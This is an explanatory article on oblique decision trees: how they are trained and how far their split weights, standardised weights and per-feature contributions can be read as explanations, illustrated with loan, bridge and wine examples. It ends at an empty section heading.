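# Interpreting oblique decision trees: how far feature weights explain their decisions

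## What an oblique decision tree is and what it means to interpret one

An oblique decision tree is a machine-learning model that classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no tests, each comparing a weighted sum of the input's features with a threshold. An ordinary decision tree works the same way, except that each test uses a single feature. Ordinary trees are popular largely because a person can follow one by hand from the first test to the final classification. Several designers of oblique trees say their models have the same advantage, because the weights in each test show how much each feature counts.

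### How a decision tree works

Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, gives a small example of an ordinary tree, built from simulated data, for deciding a bank's credit applications. The tree first checks whether the customer already has a loan with the bank, and customers who do get no further credit. For everyone else, it checks the account balance and rejects those with less than 10,354.5. Finally, it checks the age of the remaining customers and approves only those over 26.5.

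An input's features are the quantities that describe it, here loan status, balance and age. Each test is called a split because it divides the inputs that reach it into two groups, and the first split is the root. Each end point is a leaf, which holds a prediction. An input's decision path is the sequence of split outcomes that takes it from the root to its leaf. For example, a 24-year-old customer with no loan and a balance of 15,000 passes the first two tests, fails the third and ends in a leaf marked "refuse".

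A training algorithm finds the splits from past cases with known outcomes. The classic greedy procedure scores every candidate split, keeps the best one, and repeats this on each of the two resulting groups, stopping when a group contains only one class. The score usually measures impurity, the degree to which a group mixes classes. The most popular measure, Gini impurity, is 1 minus the sum of the squares of each class's share of the group.

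Suppose ten past borrowers reach a split, five who repaid and five who defaulted. Their impurity is 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5. One candidate split puts the five repayers and one defaulter on one side and the other four defaulters on the other. The two groups have impurities of 0.28 and 0, and the average, weighted by group size, is 0.17. The algorithm takes this split unless another candidate gives a lower average. It never revises a split, so one that looks best at the root can still lead to a poor tree. Marton shows this with data on survival after a heart attack, where a greedy tree does markedly worse than one whose splits were chosen jointly.

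### From one feature to a weighted sum

In an axis-aligned tree, every split has the form x_i ≥ c, with one feature x_i and one threshold c. In an oblique tree, a split has the form w·x ≥ c, where w·x is the sum w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + … + w_dx_d over all d features. The coefficients w_1 to w_d are the split weights. If all but one of them are zero, the split is axis-aligned, so axis-aligned trees are a special case of oblique ones. A sparse oblique tree lies in between because its training algorithm favours splits in which most weights are zero.

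In an invented example, an oblique decision tree decides three people's loan applications. It uses each applicant's income I, from 0 to 100 thousand, debt D, from 0 to 50 thousand, and years in their present job J, from 0 to 40. The first split approves an applicant if I − 2D ≥ 20, so its weights are 1 for income, −2 for debt and 0 for years in the job. Everyone else goes to a second split, which approves an applicant if I + 2J ≥ 80 and refuses them otherwise.

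| Applicant | I | D | J | First split: I − 2D (needs 20) | Second split: I + 2J (needs 80) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 50 | 10 | 5 | 30 | not reached | approve |
| Ben | 85 | 10 | 5 | 65 | not reached | approve |
| Cleo | 40 | 15 | 10 | 10 | 60 | refuse |

Ada and Ben pass the first split, and their paths end there. Cleo's debt takes 30 off an income of 40, which leaves 10, and Cleo falls 20 points short of the threshold at the second split.

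The two kinds of tree also divide the space of possible inputs differently. Each applicant is a point in a space with one axis per feature. An axis-aligned split sets a minimum or maximum for one feature, so the inputs that share a path fill a box with sides parallel to the axes. The approved customers in Marton's tree occupy such a box, with no loan, a balance of at least 10,354.5 and an age above 26.5. An oblique split cuts at a slant, along a line for two features, a plane for three, and a hyperplane (the equivalent in more dimensions) for more than three. The inputs that share a path then fill a region with flat, slanted faces. Cleo's leaf is such a region, bounded by the planes I − 2D = 20 and I + 2J = 80 and by the limits of the three features. Its debt limit depends on income. An applicant with an income of 40 fails the first split with any debt above 10, and one with an income of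 70 fails it with any debt above 25.

An axis-aligned tree can only approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase. To approximate the first loan split alone, it could cut income at 20, 40, 60 and 80, refuse everyone below 20, and set debt ceilings of 5, 15, 25 and 35 in the successive higher bands. This takes eight splits and is still wrong on 4 per cent of the rectangle of possible incomes and debts. Sixteen splits reduce the error to 2 per cent, while the single oblique split has none.

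How much oblique splits shrink a tree depends on the data. In *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees* (1994), Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg compared several methods. When the task was to tell faint stars from faint galaxies, their oblique trees averaged 13 leaves, against 78 for the axis-aligned program C4.5. On Fisher's iris data, every method produced trees with three to five leaves.

### Where oblique trees came from and how people train them

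An oblique split is much harder to find than an axis-aligned one. With n training cases and d features, there are at most n·d distinct axis-aligned splits, and a computer can try them all. The number of distinct oblique splits can reach 2^d times the number of ways of choosing d cases out of n. For 1,000 cases and three features, that means at most 3,000 axis-aligned splits but up to about 1.3 billion oblique ones. Finding the oblique split that misclassifies the fewest cases is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast as the number of features grows.

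Oblique splits date from 1984, when Leo Breiman and colleagues included them in CART (Classification and Regression Trees). Loh (2015), in *Brief history of classification and regression trees*, lists them among CART's additions to earlier tree programs and describes the search for them as random. Murthy and colleagues, who wrote their own version from the published description, say the search is fully deterministic, adjusts one weight at a time, and can get stuck at a split that no single adjustment improves. Their 1994 system, OC1 (Oblique Classifier 1), holds all weights but one constant, calculates for each training case the value of the remaining weight at which that case would change sides, and picks the best cut-off among those values. It adds randomness by shifting the whole hyperplane in a random direction when no weight yields an improvement, and by repeating the search from several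 random starting positions. OC1 keeps the oblique split only if it beats the best axis-aligned one.

Local search of this kind is still in use. *ORCAID* (2026), a method for turning the behaviour of reinforcement-learning systems into readable trees, starts from random hyperplanes and refines them with an evolutionary algorithm. Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2021), in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, explain a different method, tree alternating optimisation. It fixes the shape of the tree and improves one split at a time, leaving the rest of the tree unchanged. For each training case that reaches a split, one side leads to a lower error, and the algorithm fits a linear classifier that sends as many cases as possible to their lower-error side. A penalty on the size of the weights drives many of them to exactly zero, which makes the tree sparse.

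Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, needs a model whose output varies smoothly with its weights, but a tree's output jumps when an input crosses to the other side of a split. Many researchers therefore replace each split with a probability during training and convert it back to a hard split afterwards, which loses some accuracy. *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (Panda, Genest and Easwaran, 2026) avoids this conversion by using a neural network that classifies inputs exactly as a hard oblique tree does and has one trainable weight for each split weight. *Hinge Regression Tree* (2026), which predicts numbers instead of classes, uses a Newton-type method to obtain each splitting hyperplane from a pair of linear models.

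Exact solvers search for the best possible tree of a given size. Although there are infinitely many hyperplanes, they can divide a finite set of cases in only finitely many ways. He (2025), in *Optimal hypersurface decision trees*, enumerates these divisions using hyperplanes that pass through data points, which is practical only for small trees. Other exact methods use a general-purpose optimiser. *Proper decision trees* (2025) casts doubt on the best known of these methods, by Bertsimas and Dunn, after finding that it returned a tree that was not optimal.

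The methods that need the least computation use direct formulas. *HHCART* (Wickramarachchi, Robertson and colleagues, 2015) calculates the main direction in which each class spreads, reflects the data so that this direction lies along an axis, and then needs only an axis-aligned search. *LHT* (Li, Xu and Armstrong, 2025) sets each weight in proportion to the difference between the two classes' averages on that feature, without a search. A split weight can therefore be a penalised regression coefficient in one tree and a difference of averages in another, although both trees are written in the same form.

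### What a person may ask of a tree

"Interpretable" can mean several things, depending on what someone wants to know about the tree. An auditor may ask what one split tests. In the loan tree, the second split tests whether income plus twice the years in the job reaches 80. The bank's manager may want to know which features matter overall, perhaps to decide which documents applicants must supply. Cleo will ask why the bank refused and what would have changed the answer.

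Research on explanation makes similar distinctions. *Questioning the AI* (2020) sorts users' questions into types such as how the system works, why it made a prediction, why it did not make another, and what would happen if the input were different. According to *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), people ask "why not?" when a prediction surprises them and "how to be that?" when they want a better outcome. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) includes the question of which changes would leave the decision the same, which an approved applicant such as Ada might ask.

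Two of these questions have formal counterparts in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025). An abductive explanation is a set of features that were sufficient for the decision, and a contrastive explanation is a smallest change that would reverse it. For Cleo, the first would be a list of facts that guaranteed her refusal and the second would be advice on how to get the loan, and neither need contain the other.

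An explanation can be local, covering one decision, or global, covering the model's behaviour over all inputs. The same feature can matter differently in each. In the lending example of *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026), income settles the outcome for one applicant almost regardless of age, yet income alone may explain little across all applicants if the model's decisions depend on combinations of features. Years in the job are similar in the loan tree. They play no part in Ada's approval, which would stand after 0 years or 40, but for Cleo they enter the sum at the second split. How much they matter to the tree as a whole depends on how many applicants fail the first split, which can't be read from the weights.

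### The claim that the weights make the tree interpretable

An oblique split gives every feature a coefficient, and these coefficients might answer some of the questions above. Murthy and colleagues wrote in 1994 that "one might hope" the coefficients would reflect the relative importance of the features, but they still advised users to remove irrelevant features before training.

Many people who build oblique trees doubt that they are easy to interpret. *NSOTree* (2023), which applies them to survival data, warns that an oblique split combines features in a way that makes the importance of each hard to separate. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) calls oblique trees difficult to interpret on most datasets because each split involves so many features. Marton and Laack have the same reservation about splits with few zero weights, and Laack's algorithm, *CART-ELC*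 (2025), caps the number of features per split. *ODTE* (2024) accepts some loss of interpretability in exchange for a more compact tree.

Hada and colleagues answer this objection with sparsity. They call their trees "very interpretable" because the trees are small and each split uses only a few features. In civil engineering, *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) defends its trees as familiar to engineers, because a weighted sum of the conditions of a bridge's parts resembles the health index they already use and a split resembles the trigger for a repair.

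The claim appears in its strongest form in two papers on the same model. In *Learning Hyperplane Tree*, Li, Xu and Armstrong (2025) call the model "fully interpretable" and take the absolute value of a weight as the significance of its feature. In their later paper, Li and colleagues write that "explicit feature weighting at each split provides inherent interpretability", and that one can quantify what each feature contributed to the outcome by following a decision path.

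## What the weights of a single split say

Li and colleagues claim that the size of a weight shows how much its feature matters. This is easiest to check at a single split, which is a linear rule with two outcomes. The signs of a split's weights, the ratios between them and which weights are zero usually have a definite meaning, but the sizes of the weights have no meaning until someone chooses units for the features.

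### The boundary and the distance to it

The boundary of the split w·x ≥ c consists of the inputs for which w·x = c. If a and b are two such inputs, then w·(a − b) = w·a − w·b = 0, so w is perpendicular to the line between them. This holds for any two points on the boundary, so w is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the inputs that pass. The weights therefore determine the boundary's tilt, and changing the threshold c moves the boundary without tilting it.

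The sum w·x is the input's score. Subtracting the threshold c and dividing by the length of w gives the input's signed distance from the boundary, (w·x − c)/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the square root of w_1² + … + w_d². The first loan split, I − 2D ≥ 20, has weights 1, −2 and 0, so ‖w‖ is √5, or about 2.24. Ada scores 30, so she is (30 − 20)/2.24, or about 4.5, inside the boundary. Ben is 20.1 inside it, and Cleo is 4.5 outside. The borderline applicant closest to Ada has an income of 48 and a debt of 14.

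These distances depend on the units, so they are not a reliable measure of how clear each decision was. If the bank records debt in single euros, the same split becomes I − 0.002D ≥ 20. Now ‖w‖ is almost exactly 1, Ada's distance is 10 and Ben's is 45. Both distances have grown by the same factor, so the applicants keep their order. The second split adds thousands of euros to years, so a distance from its boundary has no natural unit.

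### What one feature is worth in terms of another

The sound way to read two weights is as an exchange rate between their features. If feature i changes by Δ_i and feature j by Δ_j, the score stays the same when w_iΔ_i + w_jΔ_j = 0, or Δ_i = −(w_j/w_i)Δ_j. In the first loan split, two thousand of extra income offsets each extra thousand of debt. In the second, I + 2J ≥ 80, each extra year in the job offsets two thousand less income. Because the rule is linear, the rate is the same for rich and poor applicants and for clear and borderline cases.

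The rate depends only on the ratio of the weights, so multiplying the whole rule by a positive number does not change it. For example, the same people pass the split whether it is written as 10I − 20D ≥ 200 or I − 2D ≥ 20. The signs of the weights also stay the same, and zero weights stay zero. In both versions of the first split, debt counts against passing and years in the job cannot affect the outcome.

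However, an exchange rate applies only to its own split, and a trade that is neutral there can change the decision at another. Suppose Cleo had five fewer years in the job and ten thousand more income. Her score at the second split would still be 60, but she would not reach that split. Her income of 50 and debt of 15 would give her exactly the 20 that the first split requires, which sends her down the other branch.

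After pruning, the tree in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* has a single split, which uses s_1 and s_2, the shares of a steel girder in the best and second-best of four condition states. The tree orders repair if 5.72s_1 − 0.663s_2 − 3.88 ≤ 0, and cheaper maintenance otherwise. Maintenance therefore requires s_1 to exceed 0.678 + 0.116s_2, so ten more percentage points in the second state raise the share required in the first by only 1.2 points. Since the shares cannot add up to more than one, the required share always lies between 67.8 and 71.2 per cent, and the rule is roughly to repair the girder unless more than about 70 per cent of it is in the best state.

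The paper summarises the rule more loosely. It recommends repair if both shares are low or if the second state is much more common than the first, and says maintenance may be enough if the first is more common. By that summary, a girder with 60 per cent in the first state and 30 per cent in the second might need only maintenance, but its score is −0.65 and the tree's output is repair. The summary reflects the signs of the two weights but leaves out how unequal they are in size and how high the threshold is.

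### Why the size of a weight depends on the units

Multiplying all values of a feature by a and dividing its weight by a leaves every score unchanged. This is why debt's weight changes from −2 to −0.002 when the bank records debt in single euros instead of thousands. No applicant's decision changes, and one euro of debt still offsets 0.002 thousand, or two euros, of income, so the exchange rate is the same. The ranking of the features by the raw size of their weights does change, because debt's weight is twice the size of income's in the first version and a five-hundredth of it in the second.

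A common remedy is to standardise each weight by multiplying it by the standard deviation of its feature. The standardised weight is the change in the score when the feature rises by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation. If applicants' incomes have a standard deviation of 20 and their debts have one of 5, the standardised weights are 20 and −10, so income has the larger standardised weight despite its smaller raw weight. Another remedy is to rescale each feature to run from 0 to 1, which makes the two weights in this example equal in size.

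| How the first loan split measures its features | Weight of income | Weight of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Both in thousands of euros | 1 | −2 |
| Income in thousands, debt in single euros | 1 | −0.002 |
| Both as fractions of their range (100 and 50) | 100 | −100 |
| Both in standard deviations (20 and 5) | 20 | −10 |

All four rows describe the same test, with the same exchange rate once converted. They disagree about which feature has the larger weight.

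The effect is just as clear in real data. The scikit-learn tutorial *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* fits a linear model to the wages of 534 people surveyed in 1985. Union membership has the largest raw coefficient, at 0.117 in absolute value, compared with 0.055 for a year of education, 0.035 for a year of experience and 0.031 for a year of age. Multiplying the coefficients by the features' standard deviations gives about 0.43 for experience, 0.36 for age, 0.14 for education and 0.05 for union membership. (Age and experience rise together in these data, which makes their coefficients unstable.) The tutorial wrongly describes the coefficients as dollars per hour. The model predicts the logarithm of the wage, so a year of education raises the predicted wage by about 13 per cent.

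There is a good argument for using standardised weights to measure a feature's influence on the score. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) cites a result by Hooker and colleagues that, in a linear model, the features with the largest standardised coefficients also have the largest permutation importance. Permutation importance measures how much a model's predictions worsen when one feature's values are shuffled among the cases. Shuffling feature i changes a case's score by w_i times the difference between two randomly chosen values of that feature, and the root-mean-square change is √2 times the standardised weight.

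A standardised weight still depends on the population as well as the rule. Suppose a second bank used the same loan tree, and its applicants' incomes had a standard deviation of 10 and their debts a standard deviation of 20. The standardised weights would be 10 for income and −40 for debt, so debt would now rank first even though the rule was the same.

The same freedom makes it meaningless to compare raw weights at different splits. Income has a weight of 1 at both loan splits, but rewriting the second as 10I + 20J ≥ 800 gives it a weight of 10 there. An analyst can normalise each split, for instance by dividing its standardised weights by the sum of their absolute values. Income then has two thirds of the weight at the first split and debt one third. At the second split, the analyst must still choose whether to standardise by the spread among all applicants or only among those who reach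 it. Those applicants have all failed the first split, so their incomes probably vary less than those of applicants in general.

Li and colleagues divide the weights at each split by the largest of them, so the leading feature always has a weight of 1 or −1. In their tree for one class of wines, the leading feature is the amino acid proline at the first split, alcohol at the second and ash at the third. These three weights are equal in size however much the classes differ on each feature. The weights therefore rank the features within a split, but they don't show which split separates the classes best or how much each split matters to the whole tree.

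### Normalising the data before training

Changing a feature's units before training can produce a different rule, while changing them afterwards only rewrites the same rule. This happens with the method of Li and colleagues, which takes its weights from differences between class averages. Suppose that at some split the approved applicants average 12 thousand euros more income and 6 thousand less debt than the refused. The weights are then 1 for income and −0.5 for debt, so a thousand euros of debt offsets 500 euros of income. If debt is measured in euros instead of thousands, its difference becomes 6,000 and the weights become 0.002 and −1. A thousand euros of debt then offsets 500 million euros of income, so income has practically no effect on the decision.

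Penalties on the size of weights, which produce sparse oblique trees, also depend on the features' units. If a feature is recorded in units a thousand times smaller, a weight of −0.002 has the same effect on the score as −2 did before. A penalty proportional to the weight's absolute value is then a thousand times smaller, so the tree is penalized less for keeping the feature.

For these reasons, many people normalise features before training. Li and colleagues did so for all their datasets except MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose features are pixel brightnesses on a shared scale. *ORCAID* scales its continuous features to run from 0 to 1. According to Murthy and colleagues, the original CART procedure normalises the features separately at each split, then converts the finished split back to the original units. Their own version of CART left this step out.

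If that last conversion is left out, readers have to do it themselves. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 55 and a debt of 12. If z_I and z_D are an applicant's income and debt in standard deviations above the average, the first loan split becomes 20z_I − 10z_D ≥ −11. One standard deviation of debt offsets half a standard deviation of income, which is correct but of little use to an applicant. Converting the rate to euros requires both standard deviations, and converting the threshold also requires the averages. If a published tree omits these figures, readers can still rank the features by standardised weight, but they can't recover the rule in euros.

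### How much a feature contributes to one input's score

The weights describe a rule for everyone, but Ada may want to know how her own debt affected her score. An obvious answer is the weight times the value, −2 × 10 = −20. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) treats the weight as the natural way to explain a linear model as a whole and this product as the natural way to explain one prediction, and shows that both are special cases of a general result. But Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that the product implicitly compares the value with zero.

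In general, the contribution of feature i is w_i(x_i − r_i), where r_i is a reference value. The contributions of all features sum to w·x − w·r, the difference between the input's score and the reference's score. *Interprétabilité des modèles* (2020), a French study of methods for insurance, derives this with the average as the reference. *The Explanation Game* (2019) similarly requires additive attributions, by definition, to sum to the difference between the model's output and a reference output.

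The choice of reference can reverse the sign of a contribution. Ada, who has an income of 50 and a debt of 10, passes the first loan split by 10 points. The contributions are as follows.

| Reference | Income and debt of the reference | Contribution of income | Contribution of debt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 and 0 | +50 | −20 | 30 |
| Average applicant | 55 and 12 | −5 | +4 | −1 |
| Borderline applicant with Ada's debt | 40 and 10 | +10 | 0 | 10 |
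| Borderline applicant with Ada's income | 50 and 15 | 0 | +10 | 10 |
| Nearest borderline applicant | 48 and 14 | +2 | +8 | 10 |

Ada's debt counts 20 points against approval compared with having no debt, but 4 points in favour compared with the average debt of 12. Both figures are correct, but neither explains why Ada passed, because the split compares the score with a threshold of 20, not with zero or the average. To account for the 10 points by which Ada cleared the threshold, an analyst has to compare Ada with an applicant who scores exactly 20. There are many such applicants, and the choice among them determines whether income gets all the credit, debt gets all of it, or they share it.

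Which borderline applicant is nearest depends on the units, so picking the nearest one is not a neutral choice. If debt is measured in single euros, the nearest applicant has an income of 40 and practically the same debt as Ada, so nearly all the credit moves from debt to income.

Normalising the data also sets a reference, often without anyone noticing. After standardisation, zero stands for the average, so weight times value gives Ada's debt +4. After scaling to the range from 0 to 1, zero stands for the lowest value, and the same formula gives −20. Chen and colleagues call the choice of a single reference somewhat arbitrary and prefer to average over many. At a linear split, averaging over all applicants as references gives the same result as using their average as the single reference, because the mean of w_i(x_i − r_i) is w_i times the difference between x_i and the mean of r_i.

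A claim that one can "quantify each feature's contribution" at a split, as Li and colleagues put it, is therefore incomplete without a stated reference point.

### Yes-or-no features and categories

A feature with only two values, coded 0 and 1, adds a fixed bonus or penalty. Suppose the first loan split included a 15-point bonus for home owners, making the rule I − 2D + 15H ≥ 20, with H = 1 for owners. Owners would then need 5 points from income and debt, instead of the 20 that others need. If the bank coded renting as 1 instead, the rule would become I − 2D − 15R ≥ 5, which changes the sign of the weight and the threshold but leaves every decision the same.

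Contributions measured from zero change under such a recoding. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. A man's gender contributes 0 to his prediction if men are coded as 0 and −10 if they are coded as 1, although the two models are equivalent. Contributions measured from the average do not depend on the coding. Chen and colleagues object that nobody in the data has the average gender, half female and half male. This objection is weaker for a linear rule, because the contribution measured from the average is also the average of comparisons with real people. A man's gender contributes 0 compared with another man and −10 compared with a woman, so the average is −5 if the data contain as many women as men.

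Standardised weights have a different weakness with 0/1 features, because they depend on how common the value 1 is. The standard deviation of such a feature is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of cases with the value 1. If half the applicants own a home, the standardised weight of ownership is 7.5, and if one in a hundred does, it is 1.5. Each owner gets the same 15 points in both cases. A feature with a small standardised weight can therefore decide the split for the few people who have it.

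Linear rules usually represent a feature with several categories by one-hot coding, which gives each category its own 0/1 column and sets exactly one column to 1. Adding the same number to the weights of all these columns and to the threshold changes no decision, so only the differences between the weights are meaningful. In scikit-learn's wage model, clerical work has a coefficient of only 0.00004, but being a clerical worker still matters a great deal to the prediction. Service work has a coefficient of −0.091 and management one of 0.091, so the model predicts a clerical wage 23 per cent above that of an otherwise identical service worker and 19 per cent below a manager's.

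The bridge rule has the same ambiguity, because the shares of the four condition states always add up to one. Adding 0.663 to all four weights and to the threshold turns the test for maintenance into 6.383s_1 + 0.663s_3 + 0.663s_4 > 4.543. The second state now has no weight and the two worst states have positive ones, but every girder gets the same treatment as before. Again, the differences between weights stay the same. Moving one per cent of the girder from the best state to the worst lowers the score by 0.057 in both versions, so the published zero weight on the worst state does not mean that this state has no effect on the decision. The training penalty favours the published version only because its sum of absolute weights is smaller, 6.4 against 7.7.

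*ORCAID* avoids these difficulties by keeping yes-or-no features and categories out of its weighted sums. Each gets its own split, which tests whether the input belongs to the category. But such a tree cannot trade off a category against a number within one split. To give home owners their 15 points, it would first have to separate owners from non-owners and then repeat the income-and-debt split on each side, with different thresholds.

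### The one-feature split

An axis-aligned split has only one weight, which can be divided out, since 3x ≥ 30 is the same test as x ≥ 10. That leaves only the threshold to interpret, and it is in the feature's own units. The account balance threshold of 10,354.5 in Marton's credit tree becomes 10.3545 if the balance is measured in thousands, and nothing else about the split changes. A 24-year-old who fails that tree's age test is 2.5 years short. This shortfall is measured from the threshold and is due entirely to age, because the split uses no other feature.

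One-feature splits can also be kept after some changes to the features that would make an oblique split impossible to express as a weighted sum. If the bank replaced every positive balance with its logarithm, the split would only need the logarithm of the old threshold, because the customers would stay in the same order. If the bank did the same to income and debt, I − 2D would no longer be a weighted sum of the features. A greedy training algorithm for axis-aligned trees uses only the order of the values to group the training cases, so it finds the same groups with or without normalisation.

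Marton concludes that axis-aligned splits simplify interpretation and oblique ones complicate it. This is largely right for a single split, but an axis-aligned split also expresses less because it has no exchange rate between features. In Marton's tree, a customer with a balance of 10,000 gets no credit at any age. An axis-aligned tree can let income make up for debt only through a staircase of splits, like the one for the first loan split. The reader then has to work out the exchange rate from the steps, where the debt ceiling rises by 10 for every 20 of income.

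## Whether a large weight means an important feature

A split's weights determine how much one feature must change to offset a change in another, whichever algorithm found them. Li and colleagues also treat the size of a weight in their Learning Hyperplane Tree as its feature's importance. Whether this is right depends on what "importance" means and how the algorithm chose the weights. A feature can have a large weight because its values differ between the classes. A feature whose values are the same in both classes can also have a large weight because it corrects another feature.

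### A feature that helps without differing between the classes

Suppose one sensor measures a signal s plus noise n, and a second sensor measures only the noise, so x_1 = s + n and x_2 = n. The signal is +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and the classes are equally common. In both classes, the noise is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.

The rule x_1 − x_2 ≥ 0, with weights 1 and −1, classifies every case correctly because x_1 − x_2 equals s. But x_2 has the same distribution in both classes, so on its own it predicts the class no better than chance. The best rule that uses only x_1 is x_1 ≥ 0, which fails when the noise has the opposite sign to the signal and is larger than it. This requires noise of more than half a standard deviation in that direction, which occurs in 31 per cent of cases.

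| | x_1 | x_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in the perfect rule | 1 | −1 |
| Difference between the class averages | 2 | 0 |
| Lowest error rate using this feature alone | 31 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Fall in the error rate when this feature joins the other | 50 points | 31 points |

Standardising the weights hardly changes them, since the standard deviations are 2.24 and 2.

Statisticians call a feature like x_2 a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example, in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a model predicts better if it compares each patient's pressure with the baseline for their age. The model therefore gives age a nonzero weight, although the disease is equally common at all ages.

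According to *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), a feature should count as important only if it is statistically related to the outcome. This requirement is sensible for a doctor, who might otherwise conclude from age's weight that it is a risk factor, but poor for an auditor who wants to know what the rule does. An input with x_1 = 3 scores 1 if x_2 = 2 and −1 if x_2 = 4, so changing x_2 alone can reverse the decision. If a bank's model used age in this way, an auditor relying on a measure that gave age no importance would miss its effect on decisions.

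### How the Learning Hyperplane Tree chooses its weights

Li and colleagues train a separate tree for each class to distinguish it from all the others. A feature's weight at each split is the difference between its average among cases in that class and its average among the rest, scaled so that the largest weight in absolute value is 1 or −1. The method drops features whose weights are smaller than a cut-off β in absolute value. Setting β to 0 keeps every feature, while setting it to 1 keeps only the feature with the largest weight (barring ties), which makes the split axis-aligned.

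The threshold comes from the scores of the training cases. If it equals the lowest score of any target case, all cases below it belong to other classes, and that side becomes a pure leaf. Li and colleagues consider this position and three like it, and choose the one that puts the most cases in a pure leaf. If none isolates a preset minimum number of cases, they use the average of the highest and lowest scores of the two groups. The algorithm then recalculates the weights for the remaining cases. A pure-leaf threshold depends on one extreme case, so a single mislabelled case can move it a long way.

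Each leaf has its own coefficients, in a linear function that estimates, from 0 to 1, how far an input belongs to the target class. Li and colleagues fit a straight line to each feature separately, add the lines together and choose the constant that makes the average prediction correct. A pure leaf gives the same result for every input, but the result in a mixed leaf depends on the slopes of these lines, which a reader cannot infer from the split weights. Since each slope is fitted without using the other features, recording one feature twice would double its effect. A final step combines the outputs of the trees for all the classes.

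To show that the model is interpretable, Li and colleagues apply it to the Wine dataset, which has 178 wines in three classes and 13 chemical and physical measurements. They trained on 80 per cent of the wines and tested on the rest, with these results over repeated random divisions of the data:

| Cut-off β | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (per cent) | 97.6 | 97.8 | 96.8 | 93.0 | 94.1 |
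| Standard deviation | 2.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.2 |

Each test set holds about 36 wines, so misclassifying one lowers accuracy by nearly 3 percentage points. Using one feature per split instead of all of them therefore adds little more than one error per test set.

Li and colleagues also chart the feature weights at each split. In the tree for one class of wine, proline, alcohol and ash are among the features with the largest weights. They suggest that experts could use such charts to check the model's decisions or "optimize wine formulations". The charts show which features' averages differ most among the wines that reach each split. But they did not compare the weights with an independent measure of importance, or test them on data where the important features were known. No wine experts or other users took part in the study. A difference between averages also cannot show that changing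 a wine's proline content would make it a different kind of wine.

A feature can get the largest weight in a split by chance. Suppose only five target wines and five others reach a split, and the 13 features are independent of each other and unrelated to the class. The largest of the 13 differences between the two groups' means would typically be about 1.2 standard deviations, and its feature would get a weight of 1 or −1. Because fewer examples reach splits far down a tree, having the largest weight there is weaker evidence that a feature is important than having it at the root.

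An important feature can also have a weight of zero. Suppose a tree must separate healthy people from patients whose body temperature is too high or too low. If both kinds of patient are equally common and equally far from normal, patients and healthy people have the same average temperature. The formula then gives temperature a weight of zero at the root, although an axis-aligned tree could separate the groups with only two splits on temperature.

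Li and colleagues also report high accuracy, but many of their figures do not come from a tree that a person could read. They compare their method with CART and three oblique-tree algorithms on 22 datasets, and their table of settings shows that they used forests, which combine the outputs of several trees per class, on 14 of them. For the Protein dataset, they trained 100 trees for each of three classes and reached 69.1 per cent accuracy, against 68.6 for the best competitor. For Letter, they trained 50 trees for each of 26 classes, 1,300 in all, and reached 95.0 per cent against 89.1. Their method also matches or beats the others on the eight datasets where they used only one tree per class, so such trees can be accurate. But the Protein and Letter results do not show how accurate a readable version would be on those datasets.

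### What optimised weights do differently

In the noise example, the class averages differ by 2 on x_1 and by 0 on x_2, so the formula of Li and colleagues gives x_1 a weight of 1 and x_2 a weight of 0. Without x_2, a threshold midway between the class averages on x_1 misclassifies 31 per cent of cases.

Linear discriminant analysis, which Ronald Fisher published in 1936, uses the weights w = Σ⁻¹d, where d lists the difference between the class averages for each feature. The covariance matrix Σ contains the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. If both classes have normal distributions with the same covariances, no other classifier makes fewer errors.

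The variance of x_1 is 5, of which 1 comes from the signal and 4 from the noise. The variance of x_2 is 4, and so is the covariance of the two features. Σ therefore has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 4), and its inverse has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1.25). Multiplying the inverse by d = (2, 0) gives the weights (2, −2), which describe the same split as 1 and −1. (Textbooks usually use the covariances within each class, which lead to the same ratio of weights whenever that matrix has an inverse. Here it has none, because x_1 and x_2 rise and fall exactly together within a class.)

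If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances, Σ⁻¹ only rescales d, and the two methods agree. Otherwise, an optimal weight combines a feature's own difference between the classes with corrections for the other features, and a reader can't separate the two from the weight alone.

In the sparse oblique trees of Hada and colleagues, the weights are even less directly related to the classes, because the training algorithm fits each split to send cases to the side where they are classified with less error, not to separate the classes. A feature can therefore have a large weight at the root because it distinguishes two groups that each contain both classes, and later splits then separate the classes within each group.

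In the noise example, the Learning Hyperplane Tree can recover much of its loss at later splits. Suppose its fallback threshold applies at the root, making the first split approximately x_1 ≥ 0. Negative cases then pass only if their noise is above 1, and positive cases pass if it is above −1. Among the cases that pass, x_1 averages 1.28 in the negative class and 2.02 in the positive class, while x_2 averages 2.28 and 1.02. The weights at the next split are therefore 0.58 for x_1 and −1 for x_2. With these weights, one threshold puts 96 per cent of the remaining positive cases in a pure leaf.

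So x_2 goes from having no weight at the root to having the largest weight one split later, although it is unrelated to the class in the population. The root split created the relationship by selecting which cases reached the next split. The same happens in an axis-aligned tree. Every case with x_1 ≥ 0 and x_2 < 1 is positive, so a split on x_2 alone isolates 55 per cent of the positive cases that passed the root. A reader of this tree could also wrongly conclude that x_2 differs between the classes in general.

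### Recovering the association from the weights

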